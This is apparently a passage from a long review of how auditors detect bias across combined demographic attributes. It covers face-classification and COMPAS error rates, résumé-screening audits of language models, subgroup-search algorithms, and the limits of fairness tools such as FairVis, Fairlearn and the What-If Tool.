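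The paper's most practical suggestion is to combine attributes in small groups. An auditor with too little data to combine four attributes might pair sex with citizenship and age with marital status, calculate the subgroup gaps in each pair, and add those gaps. The paper's algorithm groups attributes by measuring how strongly they depend on each other. This improved the estimates on the census data, and it could also help someone decide how to use a tool that allows only two or three attributes.

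### Error rates for faces and defendants

The best-known measurements are of error rates. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. The table gives the error rates for each product.

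| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three products did much worse on women and on darker faces, so the problem was visible from single attributes. Combining the attributes showed that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the portraits but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. Anyone who looked only at skin type would have concluded that Face++ had trouble with darker faces in general, but it classified darker-skinned men almost perfectly.

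Němeček and colleagues write that the gap between subgroups was larger than the sum of the single-attribute gaps. For IBM, it was larger by only 0.5 points. The gaps of 14.7 points by sex and 19.2 by skin type add up to 33.9, and the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was 34.4. When the four subgroups are similar in size, these two figures are always close, whatever the rates in each subgroup. Calculating the skin-type gap separately for each sex is more useful. For IBM, it was about 28 points among women and 12 among men.

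Some of the African parliaments had poorer photographs than the European ones, which could have explained part of the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, who had portraits of consistent quality and included people of both skin types. Among them, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

*FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) examined COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using data gathered by the news organization ProPublica. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among people whom the police did not arrest again within two years, the false positive rate is the share who had scored above 4. This rate was 43% for African-American men, the highest of any subgroup by race and sex, compared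 with about 29% overall.

Cabrera and colleagues compared African-American men with the overall average, not with all African-Americans or all men, so it is unclear how much combining race and sex added. Almost 60% of African-American men were rearrested, compared with just over 40% of white men. A system designed for accuracy will tend to give more high scores to a group with a higher rearrest rate.

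The FairVis interface also suggested subgroups that a user might not have considered. One consisted of 249 people, mostly white women with a felony charge, and had a false positive rate of 39%. This could be a real discovery, but it could also be due to chance, because the rate is based on only the 137 or so people who were not rearrested and the software searched many groups to find it.

### Language models that screen résumés

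Résumé audits come closer to measuring acceptance rates. Researchers write fictitious résumés, give them names that Americans associate with a particular race and sex, and ask a language model to rate the candidates or choose among them. Because the researchers control the qualifications, they do not have to decide whether qualifications explain a gap, as the bank must with income.

*AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (University of Washington, 2024) reports that three language models studied by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan favored names associated with white people 85% of the time and names associated with women 11% of the time when ranking résumés. The models never favored Black men's names over white men's. A later summary by Wilson and Caliskan, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), describes Black men as especially disadvantaged.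 Comparing results by race alone would have revealed much of this bias, but comparing them by sex alone would have suggested that men in general were doing well.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a gap that a single attribute hides. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100, with work experience, education and skills drawn at random from real-world distributions. Black candidates scored on average 0.074 points lower than white candidates, a difference that was only marginally significant even with this many résumés. The table shows the scores relative to white men.

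| | White | Black | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 | +0.156 |

Being Black lowered a man's score and raised a woman's, and the two effects largely canceled out in the average for race. This is a weaker version of the four-subgroup example. It also reverses the situation in *DeGraffenreid*, where the averages hid how Black women were treated.

To show how a difference of a third of a point out of 100 could affect hiring, An and colleagues calculated what would happen if an employer hired everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of candidates. Compared with white men, Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. The impact ratio of Black men to Black women would be roughly 0.91, so a tool that only flags ratios below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8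 would not report the gap.

The same team later tested four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they write that all five models gave women higher scores. They write in one place that most of the models scored Black men lower than white men, but in another that all five did.

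More recent models may behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real job postings. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a candidate should get a phone interview, so the results are selection rates. For race, they compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in their names, and for sex, 48,048 pairs.

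GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, chose white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the newer models significantly favored white candidates or men. Nine of them significantly favored Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and ten of the twelve tested for sex favored women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either attribute. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. They suspect that developers' attempts to correct bias caused this.

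Gao and colleagues paired every job posting with candidates from all four combinations of race and sex, but they report only one race gap and one sex gap per model. The race gap averages over men and women, as in the study by An and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini might treat all four subgroups alike, or it might favor Black women and white men by equal amounts, and these averages can't distinguish the two. Claude 3 Haiku is also worth checking because it had no significant race gap but the largest preference for women. Neither check requires a new experiment, since the four selection rates can be calculated from the models' existing answers.

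The two studies also disagree about GPT-3.5. An and colleagues found that it favored women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favored men. One team asked the model for a score and the other for a yes or no, and they used different résumés and instructions. These differences can apparently reverse the direction of a gap, so an employer cannot rely on a published audit of the same model and would need to test it with its own instructions.

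Combining attributes sometimes adds little. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings for six race-and-sex groups with ratings for the same résumés without a name. One model, Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified résumé lower for all six groups. The penalty seems to have been for having any name, which dividing candidates by race and sex does not explain. But another model, LeChat-fast, rated a human resources résumé much lower for white men, a gap specific to one combination. The study found no consistent direction in the rating differences across models, résumés and groups.

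That penalty was 6.9 standard deviations, but a model that gives nearly the same rating every time has a tiny standard deviation, so even a moderate difference in ratings becomes a huge number. A difference in selection rates would be easier to interpret.

Evidence from lending is harder to apply to this question. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of US credit markets by Andreas Fuster and others, which found that machine learning predicted more accurately but increased disparities between racial groups. This result covers only race, and the résumé findings cannot show how combined attributes affect lending, because lenders see real differences in income and debt, while the résumé studies deliberately remove such differences between groups.

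### Which groups matter

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the attributes in advance, and a different choice could have led to different conclusions. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because skin tone can vary widely within one race. They used only two sexes because the products they tested did, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people.

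Himmelreich and colleagues use European examples to show how much the relevant groups depend on the setting. Hungarian Roma face discrimination in housing, French people of North African descent in employment, and people of African descent in England and Wales in criminal justice. A tool that recorded only nationality, sex and age would not separate Roma from other Hungarians, even if the user combined all three attributes.

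A more fundamental objection is that dividing data by attributes captures only part of what intersectionality means. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that a commitment to intersectionality probably requires more than estimating a model's properties. They cite similar criticism by the philosopher Youjin Kong, who asked in a 2022 paper whether "intersectionally fair" algorithms are really fair to women of color.

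In the General Motors case, a table of layoffs by race and sex would have shown the result, but not the hiring history and seniority rule behind it. A company could equalize the percentages for one round of layoffs without changing its hiring practices or seniority rule.

There is also no obvious point at which to stop dividing the data. Black women differ in age, disability and income, so their overall acceptance rate could hide opposite gaps, just as the rate for all women could. Kearns and colleagues recognize that dividing without limit leads to absurdity, because any system that makes mistakes is then unfair to the group of everyone it misclassified. Similarly, the group of all refused applicants has an acceptance rate of zero at every bank.

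Their answer is to consider only groups that a reasonably simple rule can define from protected attributes, without reference to the decisions. They mention Facebook's hate speech policy, which at the time covered any combination of listed attributes such as race, sex, religion and disability. Němeček and colleagues prefer plain combinations like this to more complicated mathematical rules because people can recognize the resulting groups and perhaps help them. Cabrera and colleagues rely on users' knowledge and automatic suggestions instead of requiring a list of groups in advance.

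These replies deal with the problem of endless division, but someone still has to choose which attributes to combine. The law supplies one list, but it would have been too short for the participant in the earlier credit study who asked about foreign workers with past late payments. A tool could compare acceptance rates for Roma applicants only if the bank recorded their ethnicity.

The thin-reading objection is a convincing answer to the claim that equal subgroup rates make a system fair. It is a much weaker reason not to calculate those rates, since the average for race would have hidden most of GPT-3.5's lower scores for Black men. Himmelreich and colleagues still compare groups, but they would require a minimum level of performance for each group instead of equality. This works well for accuracy, because higher accuracy is better for everyone. It is harder to apply to loans, because a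 minimum acceptance rate would apply to every subgroup regardless of how many of its members could repay.

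## Why the number of combined attributes is limited

Even after choosing the attributes, an auditor usually cannot examine every combination of them. The number of subgroups grows very quickly with the number of attributes, and each subgroup soon contains only a few people. Designers have responded by limiting how many attributes a user can combine, hiding small subgroups, or using an algorithm to search for combinations worth examining.

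### Counting the subgroups

To define a subgroup, one chooses some attributes and then a value for each. With M attributes, there are C(M, k) ways to choose k of them, where C(M, k) stands for M! ÷ (k! × (M − k)!). If every attribute has v values, each choice of k attributes gives v^k combinations of values. The number of groups that use up to L attributes is therefore

C(M, 1) × v + C(M, 2) × v² + … + C(M, L) × v^L

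The loan table has two attributes with two values each, so the formula gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, counting the four single-attribute groups and the four subgroups.

Sivaraman and colleagues, who developed the search tool Divisi, give the example of a dataset with 100 two-valued attributes. If each group combines at most three of them, over 1.3 million groups are possible. The exact figure is 1,313,600, the sum of the first three rows below. The last column shows the average group size if the dataset held 1,000 applications.

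| Attributes combined | Ways to choose them | Groups | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 19,800 | 250 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,293,600 | 125 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 62,739,600 | 62.5 |

For 100 two-valued attributes, raising the limit from three to four multiplies the total number of combinations by about 49. With no limit, the total is (v + 1)^M − 1, because each of the M attributes either takes one of its v values or is left out of the definition. For the same 100 attributes, that is about 5 × 10^47.

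Loan files tend to have fewer attributes but more values for each. If each of the 26 attributes in the Italian bank's file had five values, there would be 333,255 groups with a limit of three attributes per group and about 9.7 million with a limit of four. Someone who picks attributes by hand, as in FairHIL, has fewer options, but these still include 2,600 sets of three attributes and 14,950 sets of four.

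### How quickly the cells become small

Suppose the bank divides its 1,000 applications by sex, citizenship and five age bands. This makes 20 cells with an average of 50 applications each. Adding five income bands makes 100 cells with an average of 10 each.

The average overstates the size of the cells for minorities. Only 100 of the applicants in the loan table are foreign women. If they were spread evenly over the age and income bands, each of their 25 cells would contain four people, compared with 16 for citizen men. The acceptance rate for four people can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so none of these cells could have the 38% rate that foreign women have as a whole.

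Cells become small even faster if the software cuts numerical attributes into many narrow ranges, or bins. FairHIL uses a common rule that sets the number of bins to the square root of the number of records, which is about 32 for 1,000 applications. Combining citizenship, age and income could then make 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 cells, and at least 1,048 of them would be empty. If the applications fell into the cells at random, about 610 of the 1,000 applicants would be alone in their cell.

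This calculation may not match the actual subgroup cards, because Nakao and colleagues do not say which bins those cards used. One loan officer saw a rate of 54.2% for these three attributes. If that rate came from a card, the group must have had at least 24 people, so the cards probably used wider ranges.

Wider ranges make subgroups larger, but they can also hide a gap, just as averaging over subgroups can. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis found in *Looking for Trouble* that people in the COMPAS data with more than three prior offenses had a raised false positive rate, and those with more than seven had an even higher one. The number of bins therefore matters as much as the number of attributes, and a limit of three attributes guarantees little about subgroup size unless the tool also controls the bins.

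### Reasons for a limit

The FairHIL paper does not explain its limit of three attributes, so any reason for it has to be inferred. Designers of other tools have written about the difficulties of combining attributes, but mostly when discussing automatic search or crowded displays.

Computing time is often given as a reason for the limit. Němeček and colleagues warn that evaluating every subgroup separately may become infeasible, because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes. Nakao and colleagues raise the same concern about calculating all combinations automatically. This is a good reason to restrict an automatic search through hundreds of attributes, but not to stop a user from choosing a fourth. For a combination the user has chosen, the software only has to go through the applications once and count the acceptances in each cell. However many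 attributes the user combines, 1,000 applications can fill at most 1,000 cells. Even calculating all 2,600 sets of three attributes in the bank's file would mean reading an application only 2.6 million times, which is little work for a laptop.

Designers also worry about tiny subgroups. Cabrera and colleagues added a size filter to FairVis because a group of a few people is usually too small to support a conclusion. Pastor and colleagues agree, and add that a problem is more consequential when it affects more of the data. Their second argument suits a developer who wants to improve overall accuracy. It is much weaker when the concern is discrimination, because the objection Himmelreich and colleagues made to weighting gaps by group size applies here too.

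Limiting the number of attributes is a cruder way to avoid tiny subgroups than setting a minimum subgroup size, because the number of subgroups also depends on how many values each attribute has. Six yes-or-no attributes make 64 subgroups, which average about 16 people each in a dataset of 1,000, while the three attributes in the FairHIL example could make 2,048.

Limited screen space and attention are more convincing reasons. FairVis draws each subgroup as a line on a scale, and Cabrera and colleagues concede that these plots become crowded and hard to use when there are many subgroups. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) assume that subgroups defined by fewer attributes are easier to understand. They add that even a handful of suspicious subgroups can overwhelm someone who has to investigate each one.

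In FairHIL, combining citizenship with five age bands and five income bands would produce up to 50 cards, and adding a fourth attribute with five values would produce up to 250. This growth seems the most likely reason for the limit of three attributes, especially as workshop participants had asked for simpler displays. Data scientists also value simplicity. In the Divisi study, six of the 13 participants adjusted how strongly the tool favored simple rules, partly to find subgroups that were easy to explain to others. One participant wanted rules that used more than one attribute, weren't too complex, and covered around 10% of the data.

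Privacy is another possible reason to limit the number of attributes, although none of these designers gives it. If a cell contains one person, its acceptance rate reveals the decision on her application to anyone who knows her attributes. Hiding small cells does not fully solve this. Suppose a tool reports that the bank accepted 38 of 100 foreign women, and 38 of the 99 who were under 60. Subtraction shows that the bank refused the one woman aged 60 or over. Privacy would matter most for a tool open to the public or to outside auditors. It can hardly explain FairHIL's limit, since users could open the individual, anonymized applications anyway.

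### Searching for subgroups

A limit of three leaves the user with 2,600 sets of attributes to choose from and no guidance on where to begin. In subgroup search, an algorithm looks through many combinations and proposes those with unusual results, which gives the user a place to start.

FairVis begins by grouping similar people, without first choosing any attributes. Before loading the data, the user runs a standard method called k-means, which sorts records into a chosen number of clusters so that the people in each have similar attribute values. A small number of clusters gives large, loosely defined groups, and a larger number gives smaller, more distinct ones. FairVis then has to describe each cluster, which it does by calculating the entropy of every attribute:

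entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of the cluster with a particular value, and the sum runs over all the attribute's values. Entropy is zero if everyone has the same value and highest if the values are equally common. With logarithms to base 2, a cluster that is 99% male has an entropy of about 0.08 for sex, and one that is half male has an entropy of 1. FairVis lists the attributes with the lowest entropy first, each with its most common value. Users can then sort the clusters by a measure such as the false positive rate.

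Clustering uses all the attributes at once, so it needs no attribute limit, but its clusters have no exact definition. The cluster of 249 defendants described earlier included people who were not white women with a felony charge, and left out some who were. Low entropy can also be uninformative. If 95% of all applicants are citizens, citizenship will have low entropy in most clusters and appear near the top of their descriptions, even though it doesn't distinguish one cluster from another.

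Chung and colleagues tested k-means as a baseline for their tool, Slice Finder. They planted problems in artificial data and in US census data by choosing groups at random and reversing the correct answer for about half of their members, then checked which methods found those groups. On the artificial data, k-means was much less accurate than Slice Finder's two search methods. In a separate comparison on real data, its large clusters had error levels close to everyone else's. K-means probably did poorly because it groups people who resemble each other and ignores how the system treated them, so unfair decisions need not be concentrated in any one cluster. The test did not include FairVis, but the same explanation applies to it.

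### Adding one attribute at a time

Slice Finder's more thorough method starts with single-attribute groups and compares each with everyone outside it. It normally compares the size of the model's errors, but it can use other scores, such as whether the bank refused the application. To pass, a group must show a statistically significant difference and an effect size that reaches a threshold the user chooses. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the square root of the average of their variances, so it measures the gap relative to the ordinary variation between people.

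Slice Finder reports the groups that pass and adds a second attribute to those that fail. It then tests the new subgroups, adds a third attribute where necessary, and stops when it has found as many groups as the user requested or has none left to test. It does not subdivide a group that it has already reported. This saves time and keeps the definitions short, but it can miss the worst-treated subgroup.

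In the loan table, using refusals as the score, the effect size is 0.12 for women, 0.20 for foreigners and 0.43 for foreign women. With a threshold of 0.2, Slice Finder would report foreigners but not foreign women, because they are part of a group it has already reported. With a threshold of 0.3, foreigners would fall below the threshold, so the search would continue and find foreign women. A user would have to try several thresholds to discover this, and the interface provides a slider for doing so.

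DivExplorer, the tool by Pastor and colleagues, avoids this problem by calculating the result for every subgroup above a minimum size. It uses a data mining technique designed to find combinations that often occur together. Adding an attribute to a combination can never make the subgroup larger, so if a subgroup is already too small, the algorithm can skip every combination that extends it. It counts the members of each remaining subgroup and their outcomes at the same time, then subtracts the overall rate from the subgroup's rate.

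A tool can safely skip the subgroups of a group that is too small, but it can't skip them just because the group's gap is small, since adding an attribute can make the gap larger or smaller. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate for African-American men was 6.2 percentage points above the overall rate. For African-American men with no prior offenses, it was only 0.9 points above. Pastor and colleagues also created 50,000 artificial records with ten yes-or-no attributes, and introduced errors only where the first three attributes had the same value. None of those three stood out by itself, and some unrelated attributes had larger gaps by chance, but the complete search identified the right three.

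A complete search is fast enough for an ordinary loan file, so computing time is a weak argument for a low attribute limit at that scale. Pastor and colleagues report that DivExplorer typically took seconds on real datasets, and their test data included the 1,000 German Credit records used in the user studies. But Sivaraman and colleagues could not run a method based on DivExplorer on a much larger dataset, about 200,000 reviews with 2,000 attributes, because it needed too much memory.

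Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimization software, which solves problems where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, to find the combination of attribute values with the largest weighted gap without listing every subgroup. The software can guarantee that no other combination has a larger gap, but the worst cases still take exponential time. This method suits an auditor who has to check whether any subgroup's gap exceeds a fixed limit. Someone who wants to explore the data would probably prefer a list.

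### Sampling rows to save time

Sivaraman and colleagues designed Divisi for data scientists who want to search repeatedly and change their criteria as they learn more. They gave up the guarantee of a complete search to gain speed.

Divisi splits the data into a discovery set, which it searches for subgroups, and an evaluation set, which it uses for the figures it displays. It samples rows from the discovery set (100 by default) and considers only subgroups that contain at least one of them. A sampled row describing a foreign woman aged 35, for example, would lead Divisi to test "foreign" and "women" but not "men".

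For each sampled row, the search scores all the matching single-attribute groups and keeps the best 50 on each criterion, such as the rate of refusals. It then adds every possible second attribute to these groups, discards subgroups with less than 1% of the data, and again keeps the best 50. By default it stops after three attributes. This procedure is called a beam search because it extends only a limited number of promising groups at each step.

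The chance that a random sample of n rows misses a subgroup is (1 − p)^n, where p is the subgroup's share of the data. A sample of 100 rows has a less than 1% chance of missing a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data, but about a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. These chances don't depend on the size of the dataset, so the method works well for large datasets. Users can also sample only from the outcomes that concern them. With 20 rows from the loan table, the chance of missing foreign women is about 12% if Divisi samples from all applications and 4% if it samples only from refusals.

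Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with complete searches on three datasets. Divisi took about as long as a search similar to Slice Finder's on census data with 12 attributes and an airline survey with 22, but it was up to 100 times faster on the reviews. The number of checks helps explain the difference. With 100 two-valued attributes, there are 1.3 million groups of up to three attributes, and Divisi may make almost a million checks per criterion, which saves little compared with testing every group. With 2,000 attributes, there are more than 10 billion such groups, and Divisi makes at most about 20 million checks.

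The researchers also measured recall, the share of a complete search's top results that Divisi found. Recall generally improved when Divisi sampled more rows and when the minimum subgroup size was larger. They conclude that Divisi could replace a complete search on smaller datasets without losing speed or accuracy.

A beam search is least reliable at finding the kind of gap Kearns and colleagues warned about, where each attribute looks fair by itself. With the bank's 26 attributes, a row matches only 26 single-attribute groups, so Divisi would keep them all and test every pair. It would then extend only 50 of the 325 pairs on each criterion, so it could miss a gap that appears only when a third attribute is added. With 2,000 attributes, it could miss a gap that appears only when two are combined.

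### Limits that remain in a search

Automatic search tools often limit the number of attributes they combine. Divisi's default limit is three, although users can change it. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a search method that requires the user to set both a maximum number of attributes and a minimum subgroup size. DivExplorer has only a minimum subgroup size, which limits the number of attributes indirectly. With a minimum of 1%, a search could combine six yes-or-no attributes if they were independent and evenly split, because each of the 64 subgroups would contain about 1.6% of the data. If each attribute instead had five equally common values, the search could combine only two.

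Divisi's separate evaluation data protects users from some of the flukes that a search through many subgroups will find, but it also makes small subgroups even smaller. If Divisi divided 1,000 applications equally, a subgroup with 1% of the data would have about five people in each half, and the tool would calculate the displayed rate from only about five decisions.

The COMPAS results suggest what a tool limited to three attributes might miss. Pastor and colleagues considered subgroups with at least 10% of the 6,172 defendants, and listed the three with the largest gaps on each of four measures. Only two of these twelve subgroups used four attributes. One was African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offenses, who had a false positive rate of 30.8%, compared with 8.8% overall. Leaving out sex reduced the gap from 22.0 points to 21.1, so a tool with a limit of three would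 have found almost the same problem. DivExplorer can also shorten its list by removing subgroups whose gap barely changes when one attribute is dropped. However, the dataset had only six attributes, and the 10% minimum excluded most of the longer combinations, so a fourth attribute could matter more in a larger loan file.

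## What existing tools allow and display

Lenders and Calders tested six graphical fairness tools against a checklist of auditors' needs, which they drew from interview studies with practitioners. They ran five of the tools on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether a person's income is high or low. The sixth, FairSight, worked only on the German Credit data. They found that only FairVis and Microsoft's Responsible AI Dashboard fully supported combining several sensitive attributes. Google's What-If Tool could combine only two. DiscriLens, FairSight and the web version of Aequitas did not combine attributes.

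None of the six tools reported confidence intervals, which put a range around a rate to allow for chance. Practitioners in two of the interview studies had asked for them.

For each single-attribute group, Aequitas reports a ratio to a reference group and a pass or fail against a threshold that the user sets. The measure needs to be chosen with care because "equal parity" compares the number of people accepted. In the loan table at the start, it would give foreigners a ratio of 98/472, or 0.21, mainly because fewer foreigners applied. "Proportional parity" compares acceptance rates and would give 0.83.

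FairSight and DiscriLens accept only sensitive attributes with two values, so a user must divide race into two groups, such as white and non-white. FairSight ranks applicants and counts how many from each group reach the top. DiscriLens comes closer to comparing combined attributes, because it compares the two groups among people who are alike on other attributes. One example compared men and women with a high education level who worked more than 65 hours a week. The model predicted a high income for four of the six men and none of the five women. DiscriLens drew the women as circles and the men as squares, and filled in the symbols of those with a predicted high income. The symbols make clear that the results, which would be 67% and 0% as percentages, come from eleven people.

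### The What-If Tool's two attributes

Published descriptions of the What-If Tool contradict each other. Cabrera and colleagues (2019) wrote in their FairVis paper that the tool did not let users explore intersectional bias. But Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, called such analysis an important motivation for the tool's visualizations and described a performance table that users could divide by one attribute or by two together.

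The two teams may have been describing different versions. Wexler (2018) announced the first release in *The What-If Tool*, where the example of the performance view compared faces with and without brown hair, a single attribute. Another screenshot showed census records arranged by both age and marital status, so even the first version allowed some exploration of combinations. The release notes of TensorBoard, the Google software that included the tool, do not record when the performance view began to support a second attribute.

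Version 1.4 of the What-If Tool, announced in September 2019, let users divide numerical attributes into ranges when analyzing performance and fairness (Wexler, 2019, *What-If Tool 1.4 released*). Before then, combining sex with income in the performance table would have required a dataset that already contained income bands.

The disagreement continued after these changes. Nakao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that users could combine attributes to study subgroup fairness, but a comparison table in *FairCompass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) listed the tool as supporting neither group nor subgroup fairness. Published comparisons are evidently a poor substitute for checking the tools directly.

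In the performance view, those menus are "Slice By" and "Slice By (secondary)", as Google PAIR's *Adding Non-Input Features To Perform Subgroup Analysis* shows. The view lists subgroups, largest first, and gives error rates and a confusion matrix (a small table of correct and incorrect predictions). It has no column for acceptance rate, but the user can read it from the matrix as the total share of positive predictions.

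A separate view, the Datapoint Editor, draws a dot for each person. It can arrange the dots in a grid by two attributes, position them within each cell by further numerical attributes, and color them by the model's decision. A user could look at sex, citizenship and income together, but would have to estimate the acceptance rates by eye.

The limit of two attributes is also easy to get around. Google PAIR notes that the data can include attributes the model does not use. An auditor could therefore add a column that joins sex, citizenship and age band into values such as "foreign woman under 30", and the tool would treat it as one attribute. The same method should work in Aequitas. Creating the column takes only a spreadsheet formula, but that is still an obstacle for someone who chose a graphical tool to avoid preparing data.

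New users may not want to put much effort into the What-If Tool. According to the release notes for TensorBoard 2.13, its What-If Tool plugin is unsupported, and TensorBoard now redirects users to a different program, the Learning Interpretability Tool. That entry covers only the plugin, though, and the What-If Tool also ran separately in programming notebooks.

### Several limits in one dashboard

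The limits of the Responsible AI Dashboard differ between its views. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* explains that a user defines a "cohort" (a subgroup) by adding filters one after another, and it states no maximum. A table lists the saved cohorts with their sample sizes and any measures the user has chosen, which can include the acceptance rate. This is more than Lenders and Calders found in 2023, when they could see the size of only one subgroup at a time and got charts of the model's decisions without exact measures.

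However, the user has to define these cohorts individually. Comparing every combination of sex, citizenship and five age bands would mean defining 20.

Another pane, for "feature cohorts", automatically creates groups from the attributes the user selects. It shows the largest difference or ratio between any two groups. It is unclear from Microsoft's guide whether selecting sex and citizenship creates a group for foreign women, or only separate groups for women and foreigners.

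Two further views, a heat map and a tree, show where the model makes mistakes but don't show acceptance rates. The heat map accepts at most two attributes. The tree can use more, and the software chooses how to divide the data at each branch. Users can set the minimum number of people in a final branch.

The table of cohorts can also display its figures as a heat map, with colors that run from the lowest value in each column to the highest. If the lowest and highest acceptance rates were 59% and 60%, they would get the same colors as rates of 20% and 90%. A reader who looks only at the colors could mistake a one-point difference for a large one.

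The dashboard's record limit creates an additional problem for small subgroups. Microsoft states that the dashboard displays up to 5,000 records and tells users to reduce larger datasets before loading them. If a bank randomly sampled 5,000 of its 100,000 applications, a subgroup with 500 applications would be left with about 25. In the illustrations in Lenders and Calders's review, FairVis had 19,174 white men from the Adult data, while the dashboard had 297. At the same sampling rate, only about 24 of the 1,555 Black women would be included.

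### Fairlearn and Fiddler

The dashboard's fairness component comes from the Python library Fairlearn. A programmer can give Fairlearn several sensitive attributes, with no stated maximum, and it calculates the chosen measures for every combination of their values. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* warns that some combinations may have very few members and that chance affects small groups more. Fairlearn's developers "strongly suggest" displaying each group's size. The library marks empty combinations as "NaN", meaning "not a number", so that users do not mistake them for groups with a rate of zero.

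The number of people in a subgroup can still mislead, as the guide's own example shows. The example divides 18 records into six subgroups and reports recall, the share of people whose correct answer is positive that the model also labels positive. Three subgroups have two members each, and recall is 0% in two of them and 100% in the third. But only one person in each has a positive correct answer, so each figure depends on a single prediction. Subgroup size is the right number to show with an acceptance rate, but to interpret recall the user needs the number of people who should have been accepted.

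Fairlearn can also compare groups within each value of a "control" attribute, such as income band. Its developers recommend particular caution with these comparisons, because past discrimination may have affected people's incomes. If the programmer asks for confidence intervals, Fairlearn can calculate them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data. Neither the intervals nor the counts appear by default, so a programmer can still produce a table of rates without either.

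Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring AI models, reduced the comparison to one number. The older interface in its guide, *Fairness*, calculated a measure for every subgroup and displayed the lowest value divided by the highest. For acceptance rates, the guide instead described taking the ratio for every pair of subgroups and reporting the smallest. This gives the same result, because the smallest ratio is always the lowest rate divided by the highest. In the loan table, it is 38/60, or 0.63.

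A single number works well as an alert, particularly for a company that checks its models continuously, but it does not identify the subgroup responsible. The older interface also had charts and tables of the model's results for each subgroup, which would help a user find the cause. The ratio is very sensitive to small subgroups. If the bank had refused all three applicants from one subgroup, the ratio would be zero, however the bank treated everyone else. Adding an attribute can only lower the ratio or leave it unchanged, because dividing groups further never narrows the range of rates.

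Fiddler's newer documentation no longer describes this display and instead instructs customers to build fairness measures from general-purpose charts and custom metrics, and to set up alerts on them. Customers can still use several protected attributes together, and the documentation illustrates the reason with an example like that of Kearns and colleagues, in which only Black men and white women pass.

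### FairVis's strip plots

FairVis has the most elaborate display of subgroups among the six tools that Lenders and Calders tested. A sidebar shows a histogram of each attribute. If the user ticks sex and race, FairVis creates a subgroup for every combination of their values. If the user ticks particular values, it creates only the subgroup with those values. Users can combine any number of attributes.

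The center of the FairVis screen has a strip plot for each measure the user selects. Each plot marks every subgroup's value with a short line and shows the average for the whole dataset. When the user points at a subgroup's line, FairVis highlights that subgroup in every plot, so the user can easily see that a group has, for instance, average accuracy but a high false positive rate.

When the user clicks on a line, FairVis pins that subgroup, and when the user points at another, it shows the two side by side. A bar chart gives the exact values of the selected measures, a second chart gives the share of positive and negative answers in the records, and a table lists the attribute values that define each subgroup. The sidebar also overlays the two subgroups' histograms, which may show that they also differ in education or age. Cabrera and colleagues intended the comparison to help users form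 ideas about why a model treats two subgroups differently.

With the four subgroups in the loan table, a strip plot would have little advantage over a list of the rates (38%, 58%, 60% and 60%). Adding five age bands would make 20 subgroups, and reading 20 percentages is slower than noticing a line far from the rest. The plot also shows whether the other rates are close together or widely spread. A list is better for finding a particular subgroup, and FairHIL's cards also print the number of applications beside each rate.

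Strip plots can obscure how small a subgroup is, because a line's position depends only on the rate. A subgroup of three applicants looks the same as one of 400 with the same rate until the user opens the detailed comparison, which includes their numbers. FairVis has a slider that hides subgroups below a chosen size, but this can remove the people an auditor is looking for. If the applicants in the loan table were spread evenly over the five age bands, each band would contain 80 citizen men and 80 citizen women, but only 20 foreign men and 20 foreign women. Setting the slider to 25 would hide every foreign subgroup and therefore the largest gap in the data.

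Lenders and Calders give a real example of a line based on little evidence. FairVis suggested a subgroup of divorced Black women from the United States, for whom the model had a high false negative rate. The subgroup had 300 members out of about 32,000 people, but only 22 of them had a high income. The model identified three of those 22, a false negative rate of 86%. One more correct prediction among the 22 would have lowered the rate by more than four points.

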